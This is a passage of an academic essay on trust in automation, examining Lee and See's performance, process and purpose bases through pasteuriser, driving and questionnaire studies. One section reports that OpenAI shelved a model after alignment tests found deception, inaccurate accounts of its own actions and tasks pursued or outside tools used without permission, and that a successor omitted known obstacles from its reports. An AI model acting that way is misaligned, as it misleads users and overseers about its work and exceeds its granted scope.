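The reply works less well for machine learning. An engineer who wants a cruise control to keep a two-second gap can write that rule into the controller, and unless she makes a mistake, the rule expresses her intention. The developers of a learned model choose its training data and objective, but its behaviour emerges from training. They can intend the model to behave in a certain way, and test whether it does, without having written any instruction that produces that behaviour.

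Such a model still has an intended use, and its developers may still mean well, but the connection between their intentions and its behaviour is uncertain, so "embodies" is too strong a word for it. The training objective may express what they wanted poorly, and the model may do things in new situations that the objective never rewarded. Opaque mechanisms make this harder to detect, because neither developers nor users can tell what the model will do just by inspecting it. A user can therefore know the developers' intentions perfectly and still be wrong about how the system will behave.

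OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model showed more deception than its predecessor and at times did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet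 the Bar'*).

The *Journal*'s article, which Mint republished as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, describes the model as more capable than OpenAI's earlier models at doing hard tasks from start to finish without human help. Jain said it had improved on "model laziness" and described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it persist when a task becomes difficult. Training that makes a model less likely to give up may also make it less likely to stop and ask.

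The failure is hard to assign to one basis, but it fits best under process. Lee and See include integrity there, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined as adherence to principles the truster accepts, and asking before acting and reporting honestly are such principles. However, Lee and See's definition of process for machines concerns whether the algorithms suit the situation. It does not mention permission or honesty, which they had little reason to include when considering cruise controls and pump controllers. Performance is a possible answer if the customer's goals include keeping the model away from services she has not approved, though someone who looks only at the finished program would miss the problem. Neither meaning of purpose identifies anything wrong, although the tests concerned human intent, because a customer who gave the model a programming job would have been using it as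 OpenAI intended, and OpenAI wanted it to respect her limits.

Deception also affects information about performance. A driver can see the gap her cruise control leaves behind the car ahead, but a customer who hands an AI system several hours of work often depends on the system's own account of what it did. If that account is false, her record of the system's performance is false too.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case tests Lee and See's categories but provides no evidence about how users form trust. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends it for complex professional work such as building financial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the new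 model with GPT-6 Astra, the version released before the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The two did about equally well on most alignment evaluations, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A customer who judges GPT-6.2 Astra mainly by those reports is likely to overestimate its performance.

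## How the three bases support one another, and in what order they form

Users seldom have good information about performance, process and purpose at once. One driver may have read the handbook for her adaptive cruise control but never switched it on, while another has used his for a year without opening the handbook. Both can infer what they don't know, and Lee and See argue that trust depends on these inferences as well as on what people observe.

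### Inferences in both directions

The neighbour reasons from behaviour to intent. His car slows whenever a lorry ahead slows (performance), so he concludes that it measures the lorry's speed and responds to it (process). He then infers that the company that built it must want to protect drivers (purpose). The woman with the handbook reasons in the opposite direction. The handbook says the system is for motorways (purpose), so she expects a controller that follows moving traffic (process). She therefore expects it to keep a steady gap behind a lorry (performance), though she has never seen it do so.

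Lee and See conclude that a design which makes such inferences easier would lead to more appropriate trust, but this is true only if the inferences are sound. The neighbour can't tell from experience whether the controller responds to every obstacle or ignores stationary ones, because both kinds of controller behave alike in flowing traffic. The woman with the handbook assumes that the engineers achieved what they set out to do.

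There is some evidence that people judge a machine by more than its immediate results. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments with a simulated plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect the system's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component.

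A later experiment in Japan found something similar. For her University of Tsukuba doctoral dissertation, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee (not the John D. Lee of the 2004 review) asked engineering students to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. On a 100-point scale, their average trust in the pump's control was 80.8 when its display was accurate and 69.0 when the display showed random errors, although these errors did not affect how the pump responded to commands. The students may have inferred that a pump with a bad display was badly made. But they saw the pump only through its display, so they may have been unable to tell whether the pump or the display was at fault.

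### Poor correspondence and poor coherence

Inferences about the automation can also reduce trust when they conflict with what a person observes. Correspondence is the fit between the two. If the handbook leads a driver to expect a steady gap to the vehicle ahead, but her car surges and brakes on her first trip, her inference corresponds poorly with the car's performance.

Coherence is how well the bases fit one another. Suppose an advertisement presents the cruise control as protection against collisions, and then a mechanic tells the driver that it does not respond to stationary vehicles. The stated purpose conflicts with the process, so she may trust the system less even if it has never failed her.

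Lee and See's evidence for coherence comes from research on organisations. Gabarro found in 1978 that trust suffers particularly when a manager's actions do not match the intentions he conveys. Sitkin and Roth argued in 1993 that enforcing procedures to demonstrate reliability may not win trust if concerns about values go unaddressed. Gabarro's finding also partly fits Lee and See's description of poor correspondence, because staff infer their manager's intentions but can see his actions. The distinction between coherence and correspondence is clearer when process and purpose conflict, as with the mechanic, because the driver observes neither directly.

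A mismatch can reduce trust in automation only if the person recognises it as evidence about the automation. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the second officer kept to the course despite the missing buoy and the white water ahead.

### Robust and fragile trust

Lee and See claim that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several bases and quite volatile when it rests on only one. Suppose the cruise control brakes sharply on an empty road. A driver who trusted it only because it had worked faultlessly for a year has lost her only reason to trust it. Another driver has had the same experience but also knows that the radar occasionally mistakes a metal bridge for a vehicle. He can treat the incident as a known weakness in a method that otherwise suits motorways.

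Lee and See's claim that trust benefits from having several bases rests mostly on research on trust between people. They cite McKnight, Cummings and Chervany (1998) for this claim, and Rempel, Holmes and Zanna for the related claim that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour. They then use these findings to explain why trust in automation sometimes appears robust and sometimes fragile, citing work by Kantowitz and colleagues. The explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and nobody had tested it by varying the number of bases.

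Having several bases should make trust robust only when they have separate sources, because people infer bases from one another. For example, a driver may derive his beliefs about his car's performance, process and purpose entirely from how it has performed. If the car begins to fail, all three beliefs lose their support. Even when the sources are separate, robust trust is not necessarily appropriate, since it may survive a fault that ought to have reduced it.

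To test the claim for machines, an experimenter could give one group a record of good performance and another group the same record plus independent information about the mechanism and its intended use. Both groups would need to start with equal trust, because a group that starts with more trust can lose more. The experimenter would then expose both groups to the same fault and compare how much trust each lost.

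The dissertation's driving study comes fairly close. Fifty-six drivers used a simulator in which the automation controlled steering and speed. In the third of four drives, the automation failed and they had to take over. All the drivers knew beforehand that this could happen. Half also learned what the warning would look and sound like, and what might cause a failure, such as heavy fog affecting a sensor. After the failure, average trust fell by about 2 points out of 100 among the better-informed drivers and by about 5 among the rest. The difference is in the direction Lee and See would predict, but the two groups' trust did not differ reliably over the experiment. The extra information was also mostly about failures, so it did not cleanly add a second or third basis.

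### The stage theory and the pasteuriser

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described trust between partners as growing in three stages. The first is predictability, when one partner learns that the other behaves consistently. The second is dependability, a judgement of the partner's character rather than of particular acts. The third is faith, the confidence that the partner will remain caring in situations the couple have never faced. Lee and See match these stages to performance, process and purpose.

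Muir expected trust in machines to follow the same order. An operator would first notice that a machine acted consistently, then come to rely on it as a whole, and finally expect it to cope with situations beyond her experience. Zuboff had reported a similar progression among people adapting to new technology at work.

Muir and Moray tested the prediction with a simulated pasteuriser. According to the Tsukuba dissertation, the participants were six male engineering students, who trained for at least seven sessions and until they scored 80 per cent. They had to pasteurise as much milk as possible and could set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The pump responded exactly, with a constant error or with a variable error, and its display was accurate or wrong in the same two ways. The students ran each of the nine resulting versions of the plant four times.

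The students rated the pump's predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. Muir and Moray calculated which rating best predicted overall trust at three points: the first training session, the last one, and the final run with an error-free pump and display. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, then predictability, which reversed the order Muir had proposed.

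This result is fragile. If each student supplied one set of ratings at each point, each comparison used only six sets, too few to separate three closely related qualities. The result also shows which rating was most closely related to trust, not how much trust the students had. Muir and Moray reported that trust changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions, so a theory of stages had little growth in trust to explain.

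### Levels instead of stages

Lee and See accept the reversed order but argue that performance, process and purpose are levels of abstraction, not stages of development. A person can have information at any level at any time, so the order in which the bases matter depends on what that person learns first. Couples usually start without a written description of each other's intentions, but the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had much experience of its performance, and their purpose-level trust was high from the start.

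If the order depends on information, it should also vary in trust between people. Lee and See cite temporary groups, whose members must trust each other quickly, and virtual teams, in which every type of trust appears at the beginning. They also cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which people handed control either to automation or to what they thought was another operator. Trust developed similarly in both cases and fell quickly when performance declined.

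For trust based on a stated purpose, Lee and See cite a study by Nass and Moon in which people thought a television set that showed only one kind of programme, such as news, had better content than a general set. The result suggests that a label can shape expectations, though the viewers had nothing at stake.

### The replications

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the pasteuriser experiment with students and found that dependability, not faith, was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. Jieun Lee's dissertation reports matching results from a pasteuriser experiment, but it may be the same experiment, so the two reports should not count as independent confirmations.

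In the dissertation's version, twelve male students took part, but three let the plant crash, which left nine for the analysis. The table gives the percentage of the variation in overall trust that each rating accounted for.

| When students rated the pump | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42 | 90 | 45 |
| First training session | 83 | 92 | 69 |
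| Last training session | 42 | 86 | 26 |
| Error-free version of the plant | 69 | 90 | 52 |

Dependability was the strongest predictor of trust throughout, but this result is less certain than it looks because students who found the pump dependable also tended to find it predictable. On two of the four occasions, the ratings overlapped too much to separate reliably. After the first training session, a model with predictability and faith but without dependability still accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in trust.

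The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The dependability question asked how much students could count on the pump to do its job, and the overall question asked how much they trusted it. These questions are so similar that it is unsurprising the answers matched closely. The questions also don't fit Lee and See's bases well. The dependability question did not mention how the pump works (process), and the faith question asked whether the pump would cope with other conditions in the future, not why anyone built it (purpose). The results are therefore only loosely related to these two bases.

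The students also left the pump on automatic for about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in Muir and Moray's original experiment. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, and that the students found manual control hard and lacked confidence in it.

When she repeated the experiment with twelve engineering students, half of them women, dependability was again the best predictor on three of four occasions. But at the end of training, faith accounted for 72 per cent of the variation and dependability for 24. She suggests that faith becomes more important once people feel they understand the machinery. Her data on this are mixed. Faith was the best predictor when students said they understood the heater, but dependability was the best when they said they understood the pump, the part they were rating for trustworthiness.

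In the driving study, dependability was the strongest predictor on most occasions, including immediately after the instructions, before anyone had driven. Faith was the strongest predictor among the less-informed drivers after their practice drive. However, the dissertation prints the same question for faith and dependability. This may be a misprint, but if the drivers answered the same question twice, any difference between the two ratings is noise.

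### Whether any order could refute the reply

No order on its own could refute Lee and See's reply. If faith comes first, they can point to a written description, and if predictability comes first, they can say the users learned by watching. The replication is slightly awkward for them, because its students began with a detailed manual and faith still did not come first. But a defender could answer that the manual covered how the plant worked more than what it was for.

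An experimenter could test this reply by controlling what people learn about the machine. One group could read only a statement of its purpose, another could study its mechanism, and a third could watch it run without any explanation. Lee and See's account implies that a different basis should form first in each group, while Muir's original theory implies that predictability should form first in all of them. If the same basis formed first in every group, the reply would be wrong.

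The driving study varied information only to a limited extent, by giving one group of drivers fuller instructions than the other. After the instructions, dependability was the strongest predictor of trust in both groups. Jieun Lee argues that the fuller instructions made predictability matter as well, because it entered the statistical model only for the group that received them. But predictability on its own accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in trust among the better-informed drivers and 45 per cent among the others, so the fuller instructions had not strengthened its link with trust.

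Even the controlled experiment could not conclusively refute Lee and See's account, because they hold that people infer one basis from another. Someone who has only watched a machine run may already have inferred what its designers wanted, and her trust could rest on that inference. Their account would have to specify how much less an inferred basis counts than one the user has direct information about to rule this out, and the 2004 review does not.

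## Whether measured trust divides into the three bases

If people infer one basis from another as readily as Lee and See suppose, their opinions of a machine's performance, process and purpose may rise and fall together. A researcher who asked about all three would then be measuring the same opinion three times. The bases could still be useful names for kinds of information, but they would not correspond to separate parts of the user's attitude.

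### What would count as separation

Three kinds of result would support treating the bases as separate. Answers to questions about the same basis should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers about the other bases. Information about one basis, such as an explanation of how a controller works, should change the rating of that basis more than the others. The ratings should also predict different behaviour, because if they all predicted the same behaviour equally well, a single rating would be enough.

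Researchers usually use confirmatory factor analysis to check how the questions group. They first specify which questions reflect which underlying quality, or factor. The analysis then estimates how strongly the answers to each question are related to its factor, and how well the proposed grouping reproduces the correlations among all the answers.

### Plant output and faults in 1992

The names of the three bases come from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, which used the same kind of simulated plant as Muir and Moray's. Operators could choose between manual and automatic control, and the automatic controllers sometimes developed faults, some temporary and some lasting. The operators rated their trust on a separate scale for each basis.

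According to Lee and See, changes in how well the plant ran accounted for more of the variation in the performance rating than in the process or purpose ratings. The presence or absence of a fault had its greatest influence on the process rating. (Their sentence on faults compares process with "process or purpose", evidently a slip for "performance or purpose".)

This is roughly what the theory predicts. The plant's output is what the automation achieves, while a fault suggests that something is wrong with how it works. The two can also vary separately, because an operator who takes over by hand may keep output up during a fault. But the separation is imperfect. In the first of the four pasteuriser experiments in John D. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), the effects of faults on trust spread over several trials, so a trust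 rating may partly reflect a fault that has already ended.

The experiment provides less evidence about purpose, because ratings of purpose differed from the other ratings only in changing less in response to faults and changes in output. An operator learns nothing new from these events about why someone built the controllers. Lee and Moray also used only one rating for each basis, so they could not check whether several questions about the same basis would draw similar answers.

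### A questionnaire assembled from an older one

Checking that requires a longer questionnaire. Madsen and Gregor published one in 2000 on trust in computers, with 25 items covering five factors: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. In 2017, Chancey and Handley's *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* used a version that kept three of these factors, treating reliability as performance, understandability as process and faith as purpose.

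The answers were very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when each person answers a set of items similarly, was .96 for performance, .91 for process, .93 for purpose and .97 for the whole questionnaire. Alpha rises with the number of items, but such a high value for the full set still means that people who rated the system well on one basis tended to rate it well on the others. Based on these coefficients alone, a single general opinion would explain the answers about as well as three separate opinions.

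The study also tested whether trust was linked to behaviour, using a signalling system that made errors. It distinguished compliance (acting when the system gives a signal) from reliance in a narrow sense (not acting while the system is silent or indicates that all is well). Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, meaning that false alarms affected trust, which in turn affected whether people responded. As the researchers had predicted, trust did not mediate the effect of false alarms on reliance. They also argued that trust can have this mediating role only if the operator has a real choice and risks something by depending on the system, a condition close to the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition.

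The questionnaire therefore predicts behaviour, though a measure of a single general opinion could do the same. Chancey's 2016 analysis gives more support to separate bases. When risk was high, false alarms affected compliance through purpose and reliance through process. The finding about reliance is hard to reconcile with the 2017 result. The 2016 analysis also fitted a sequence in which false alarms affected ratings of performance first, then process, then purpose, much as a driver might reason from her car's behaviour to its maker's intentions. But if people give all their ratings at one sitting, as they usually do with a questionnaire, the data can be consistent with this order without establishing it.

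### When the operator is busy

Karpinsky and colleagues used the same questionnaire in 2018 with a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a moving target in position with a joystick while watching four gauges for the aircraft's two engines. An alerting system helped them with the gauges and was right 70 per cent of the time. When the joystick task became more visually demanding, participants rated the system lower for performance and process, but their ratings of its purpose did not fall.

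Here one change lowered the performance and process ratings but did not detectably change the purpose rating, so purpose seems at least partly independent. Direct evidence that performance and process fell by more than purpose did would strengthen this conclusion, since a small drop can miss statistical significance and look like no drop.

The result is also odd because the experimenters had made the joystick task harder but left the alerting system as reliable as before, so its performance and process had not changed. Perhaps the busier participants had less chance to check the alerts against the gauges, or blamed the system for their own difficulty. Either way, a person may give automation a lower "performance" rating without having seen it perform worse.

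### Three factors among 129 students

Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested the grouping most directly in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. They pooled the ratings from Karpinsky's experiment and three later ones by Sato and colleagues. All four used the same kind of flight simulation and the same alerting system, and 129 undergraduates took part. Each student rated the system several times, so the analysis could examine both differences between students and changes in each student's ratings from trial to trial.

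Performance, process and purpose emerged as distinct factors, as Lee and See's model implies. However, both models that Yamani and colleagues describe assume three factors for this questionnaire. One adds a general trust factor above them, and the other lets them correlate. A harder test would compare either model with a one-factor model, which is plausible given the alpha of .97. Chancey also co-wrote the paper, so an independent team has yet to repeat the test on this questionnaire.

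The students had also filled in the questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, which is by far the most common trust scale in human factors and AI research. The three researchers based its twelve items on people's responses rather than on a theory. They asked people to describe trust and to judge how closely various words related to it and to one another, then wrote the items from the clusters of words that emerged. Seven items express trust ("I am confident in the system") and five express distrust ("The system is deceptive").

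Yamani and colleagues found only a weak relation between the Jian and Chancey questionnaires. The trust items on the Jian scale predicted all three bases, with small to medium effects, but the distrust items predicted none of them. The two questionnaires had already given different results in individual experiments. In one, students who did three tasks gave the alerting system higher trust ratings on the Jian scale than students who did two, while the Chancey ratings did not differ. In another, a heavier task load lowered trust on the Chancey questionnaire but had no effect on the Jian scale.

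The questionnaires may be only weakly related because they measure different things, rather than because one of them is faulty. An item such as "I am confident in the system" comes close to measuring the attitude of trust, while an item about whether the user understands the system measures one of the bases. But if trust rests on the bases, ratings of the two should correlate fairly strongly, and small to medium effects are weaker than Lee and See's model implies. This may be partly because the students' system was equally reliable throughout, which gave them little reason to vary their ratings, and ratings that vary little cannot correlate strongly.

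### Körber's questionnaire and the Chinese scale

Körber's 2019 questionnaire measures the three bases separately from the attitude of trust. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2022) matches its subscales to Lee and See's model: competence and reliability stand for performance, understandability and predictability for process, and the intention of the developers for purpose. Further subscales cover familiarity, the person's general propensity to trust, and trust in the automation itself. A researcher can therefore examine how much each basis contributes to trust, which is impossible when the trust score is just the average of the bases. Körber's questionnaire includes items about the developers, whereas the Chancey questionnaire has items about faith in the machine. Körber places predictability under process, a point on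 which Lee and See were inconsistent.

In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out a weakness in Körber's work: he tested the questionnaire's reliability and validity on only 58 people. They assembled a new set of 21 items, seven for each basis, and had nine assessors, mostly researchers in psychology and human factors, judge whether each item suited its basis. They then used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groupings in the answers without fixing them in advance.

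In a survey of 326 people who had read a description of highly automated driving but had never used it, performance and process items formed a single group. A second survey, on a less advanced kind of automated driving, gave the same result. People who have never used a machine have to guess both what it will do and how it works, and they may well base both guesses on the same description. But a questionnaire that Chien and colleagues developed in 2014, also for trust before use, did produce three factors, although Cui and colleagues object that these only partly match Lee and See's definitions.

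Cui and colleagues found three factors for phone navigation, which nearly all the respondents had used, after dropping ten of the 21 items. They take this as agreement with Lee and See, but the agreement looks looser given which items grouped together.

| Name of the factor | Items that formed it |
|---|---|
| Performance | One on ability, two on reliability |
| Process | One on the definition of process, one on dependability, one on the definition of purpose |
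| Purpose | Two on faith, two on benevolence, one on understandability |

An item written to express Lee and See's definition of purpose grouped with the process items, and an item on understanding the system grouped with the purpose items. The process factor was also the least reliable. Its alpha was .62, below the .70 the researchers wanted, and people's scores on it correlated at only .55 with their scores about a month later.

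The misplaced purpose item is part of a pattern. In both surveys on automated driving, the items about using a system as its designers intended grouped with performance and process, while faith and benevolence formed a separate group. Lee and See's definition of purpose combines recognising what a system is for with sensing that it is well disposed towards the user. Cui and colleagues conclude that the two should be separated.

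Cui and colleagues also conclude that trust has two dimensions before use and three afterwards. Their design cannot establish this, because people rated automated driving, a robotic garage and temperature-controlled clothing before use, but phone navigation, robot vacuum cleaners and face-recognition payment after use. The change from two dimensions to three could reflect experience or the different products. Measuring the same people's trust in one product before and after they first use it would separate the two explanations.

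### Distrust as a separate attitude

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because people's ratings of the two had a strong negative correlation. Spain and colleagues disagreed in 2008 after finding two factors, and Yamani and colleagues also found two. On the two-factor view, distrust is an expectation of harm, not just a lack of trust.

A single scale from distrust to trust would place two different kinds of user near the middle. One is new to a system and has no reason to expect help or harm from it, so she is low on both trust and distrust. The other has had years of good service from the same system but suspects that it passes on her data, so she is high on both.

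Yamani and colleagues give "trust but verify" as an example of holding both attitudes at once, where a person is confident in someone in some respects and wary in others. This example is weaker because Lee and See can explain it without a second attitude, as trust that differs between functions or situations. For example, a driver may trust her cruise control on an open motorway but not near stationary traffic.

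Scharowski and colleagues tested the Jian scale on AI systems, replacing "system" with "AI" in its items. Each participant watched one video of a trustworthy AI system and one of an untrustworthy system. The untrustworthy system was either a chatbot that claimed the sky was brown or a self-driving car that seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing. A single-factor model fitted the ratings badly, scoring .157 on a measure of misfit that the researchers wanted below .06. A two-factor model scored .103, which was still too high, but it met the researchers' standards on two other measures.

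Trust and distrust correlated at −.70 in this study, so they shared about half their variation. Yamani and colleagues report a much weaker relation. The studies' designs may account for the difference. A car that nearly hits someone lowers trust and raises distrust at once, so showing people both very good and very bad systems strengthens the negative correlation. The students in Yamani and colleagues' flight simulator study saw only one moderately reliable system.

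The design of the questionnaire could also have produced two factors. The distrust items are all negative and come before the trust items, which are all positive. People who tend to agree with whatever they read, or to choose high numbers, will score higher on both sets, which weakens the negative correlation between them. A habit of choosing high numbers would also make trust and distrust relate differently to emotion, which Scharowski and colleagues cite as evidence for two attitudes. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. The habit would push all four correlations upwards, making the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker. Adding positively worded distrust items and negatively worded trust items would help to separate the attitude from the habit.

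For now, the two-factor result is a good reason to report trust and distrust separately. The common practice of reversing the distrust scores and averaging all twelve items hides cases in which the two do not move together. The two-factor result is weaker evidence that people hold two independent attitudes towards a machine.

### Students, alarms and borrowed questions

The main evidence for three factors comes from undergraduates at one American university, who were about 20 years old on average and took part for course credit. Cui and colleagues surveyed a broader sample, with adults up to age 70, but their results fit the three bases less neatly. Their study therefore provides little evidence that the students' results apply more widely.

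The task matters more than the students' age. Yamani and colleagues acknowledge that all their data concern one simple kind of alerting system, and that its failures occurred at random. A real failure has a cause that an operator can learn, such as a sensor that ices up in cloud. Random errors gave the students little to understand, yet they still rated how well they understood the system. They also had little reason to think about why anyone had built it. The items covered different topics, so the students' three sets of answers may have differed even if they did not draw on three kinds of knowledge about the machine. A better test would use a device with a discoverable fault and a known maker.

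Chancey and Handley's questionnaire also includes items that Madsen and Gregor wrote before Lee and See published their model. Cui and colleagues object that one idea cannot replace another just because the two overlap. Perceived reliability, for example, is only part of performance, and understandability is only part of process. The faith items share a weakness with the faith question in the pasteuriser replications, since both concern untried situations rather than the designers' intentions. The factor analysis shows that these groups of items differ from one another, but it cannot show that they match the definitions in the 2004 review.

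Some studies take their theory from Lee and See but measure trust with the scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Yamani and colleagues call this combination inappropriate because the scale's distrust items do not necessarily measure what Lee and See proposed. Their criticism is strongest against studies that draw conclusions about performance, process or purpose, because the Jian scale does not score these separately. It is weaker against studies that measure only the overall attitude and use only the seven trust items.

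A low overall trust score can result from either poor performance or poor integrity, as McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) show in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They wrote short descriptions of AI applications, such as a self-driving car and a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In one study of 270 people they varied how well the applications performed, and in another of the same size they varied integrity, meaning whether the system operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. Their exploratory analysis of the Jian scale suggested two factors, but they averaged all twelve items into one score. That score was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations lower when performance was poor, and 1.5 to 2.5 lower when integrity was poor.

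McGrath and colleagues' descriptions change one quality at a time, as a test of the bases requires. But a single average trust score can't show whether people thought the unfair assistant was incompetent, badly designed or working for someone else. The descriptions could be paired with a questionnaire that scores each basis separately. Because Lee and See place integrity under process, a lapse in integrity should then lower process ratings more than performance ratings. If both fell equally, the three bases would look much more like one opinion.

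## Analytic, analogical and affective routes to trust

In Lee and See's account, people turn information about automation into trust by three routes. On the analytic route, a person weighs evidence about likely outcomes. On the analogical route, she judges the automation by a category, a rule or a reputation. On the affective route, she responds emotionally when the automation meets or violates her expectations. Someone who feels good about a machine may rate its performance, process and purpose all highly. Lee and See expect feelings to have this kind of influence, which would help to explain why people's ratings of the three overlap so much.

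### A baggage screener and her X-ray aid

Suppose an airport screener checks X-ray images of bags with the help of software that marks suspicious ones.

She takes the analytic route when she keeps a tally. If 10 of the last 40 marked bags held something banned, she can put the chance that a marked bag does so at p = 1/4. A search takes three minutes, so each banned item costs her 12 minutes of searching on average. Searching a marked bag is worthwhile if

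p × L > c,

where L is the loss from letting a banned item through and c is the cost of a search. Researchers who treat trust within organisations as rational choice describe it in much this way. Experience improves a person's estimates of the likely outcomes, and trust rises or falls with them. The screener can also reason from the mechanism. If the software looks for dense objects, she can expect it to miss a plastic blade.

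An airport screener on her first day has no record of how the software has performed. She knows that a regulator has certified it and that the same company made the reliable machines at her last airport. A colleague tells her that it marks every laptop. She can use any of these to decide how much to trust the software without working out the odds. This is the analogical route. Lee and See warn that such trust can collapse in abnormal situations, because the assurances behind a category or a rule hold only in normal ones. Their evidence comes from trust between people. Malhotra and Murnighan found in 2002 that this trust fell substantially after a binding contract was removed.

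Some weeks later, the software clears a bag that contains what looks to her like a knife handle. She feels alarmed before she has worked out what went wrong, and she studies the next dozen images much more closely. Lee and See argue that emotions alert people to a gap between expectation and experience and redirect their limited attention. Emotions can also guide people when no rule applies and they cannot spare the attention to calculate.

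Lee and See doubt that people usually form trust by calculation. The tally is a good guide to how much the screener should trust the software, but expert decision makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative.

Lee and See compare the analytic route to knowledge-based behaviour and the analogical route to rule-based behaviour, a distinction Rasmussen drew in 1983. In knowledge-based behaviour, an operator uses a mental model of how the system functions to form and evaluate plans, as the screener does when she thinks about plastic blades. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar condition prompts a set action, such as searching every bag that a certified machine marks. Rules take less thought, which helps to explain why busy people fall back on analogy. The comparison is loose in one respect, because Rasmussen was classifying how operators act and trust is an attitude. Lee and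 See don't match the affective route to anything in Rasmussen's scheme.

### The claim that feeling outweighs analysis

The three routes also affect one another. Lee and See's diagram has lines from analysis and analogy to feeling, and bolder lines from feeling back to the other two. Trust then influences a person's intention to rely on the automation, the information she selects and how she interprets it.

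The screener's feelings can therefore shape her evidence. If she is uneasy about the software, she will open more of the bags it passes and find mistakes that a colleague who is at ease with it never sees. Both may keep honest tallies and still reach different values of p. Lee and See expect the opposite influence, in which good figures calm her, to be weaker.

Lee and See support the claim by citing a 2001 paper by Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and Welch about decisions under risk in general. Someone who knows that flying is safe may still be afraid to fly, so it is plausible that feelings often persist despite statistics. But to show that one influence is greater than the other, a researcher would have to change a person's feelings and evidence by comparable amounts. Lee and See do not propose a common measure for the two, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis about automation.

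### Card players, brain scans and gossip

Much of the 2004 review's evidence for the role of feeling comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, which Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994. Players draw cards from four decks to win money. Two decks pay more per card but carry losses that outweigh the winnings, while the other two pay less per card but produce a net gain. Healthy players learn to avoid the losing decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, kept choosing the decks with larger immediate gains, even though they could still reason well.

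In 1997, the same group measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates emotional arousal. They reported that healthy players responded more strongly before drawing from a bad deck, while the patients showed no such difference. The healthy players also began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain the danger. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis attributes these results to the body's response to past outcomes, which marks similar choices as good or bad and so steers later decisions.

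These experiments did not involve automation or anything else that acted on the participants' behalf, and the experimenters did not measure trust. Lee and See conclude only that emotional reactions "may be a critical element of trust", and the card game could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

In 2002, Rilling and colleagues scanned people's brains during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. After cooperation with another person, the scans showed activity in the orbital frontal cortex and the anteroventral striatum. After cooperation with a computer that responded to the player's moves, they showed only the orbital frontal activity. Lee and See suggest that these patterns may reflect trust and goodwill. This is uncertain because activity in a brain region is not enough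 to identify the feeling behind it. The computer was also a fellow player, whereas an autopilot works towards its user's goals. If anything, the missing activity in the striatum is a reason to be cautious about applying findings on trust between people to trust in machines.

The alarm study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) does concern automation. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings when some are false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. Lee and See count this as evidence for the analogical route, since people were responding to a reputation, but it could equally support the analytic route. A screener whose colleague tells her that half of all marked bags hold something banned may raise p from 1/4 to 1/2 and calculate as before. Response time is a measure of behaviour, so the result shows that gossip affects what people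 do, but not that it works through trust.

### Whether the card players knew

Later in 2004, Maia and McClelland's *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* challenged the claim that players make good choices before they know why. In their 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues had asked players open questions about what was going on in the game. On average, players had a hunch about the decks after about 50 cards and could explain it after about 80. Maia and McClelland instead asked detailed questions about each deck and found that players knew enough to guide their choices much earlier, before the point at which the 1997 experiment had shown a difference in skin responses.

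Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their critics had tested no patients and recorded no skin conductance. They also pointed to Maia and McClelland's finding that players reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it, and argued that emotion may act between what people know and what they do. This version suits Lee and See better than the original hypothesis because they also place trust between belief and action, and do not need feeling to come before knowledge.

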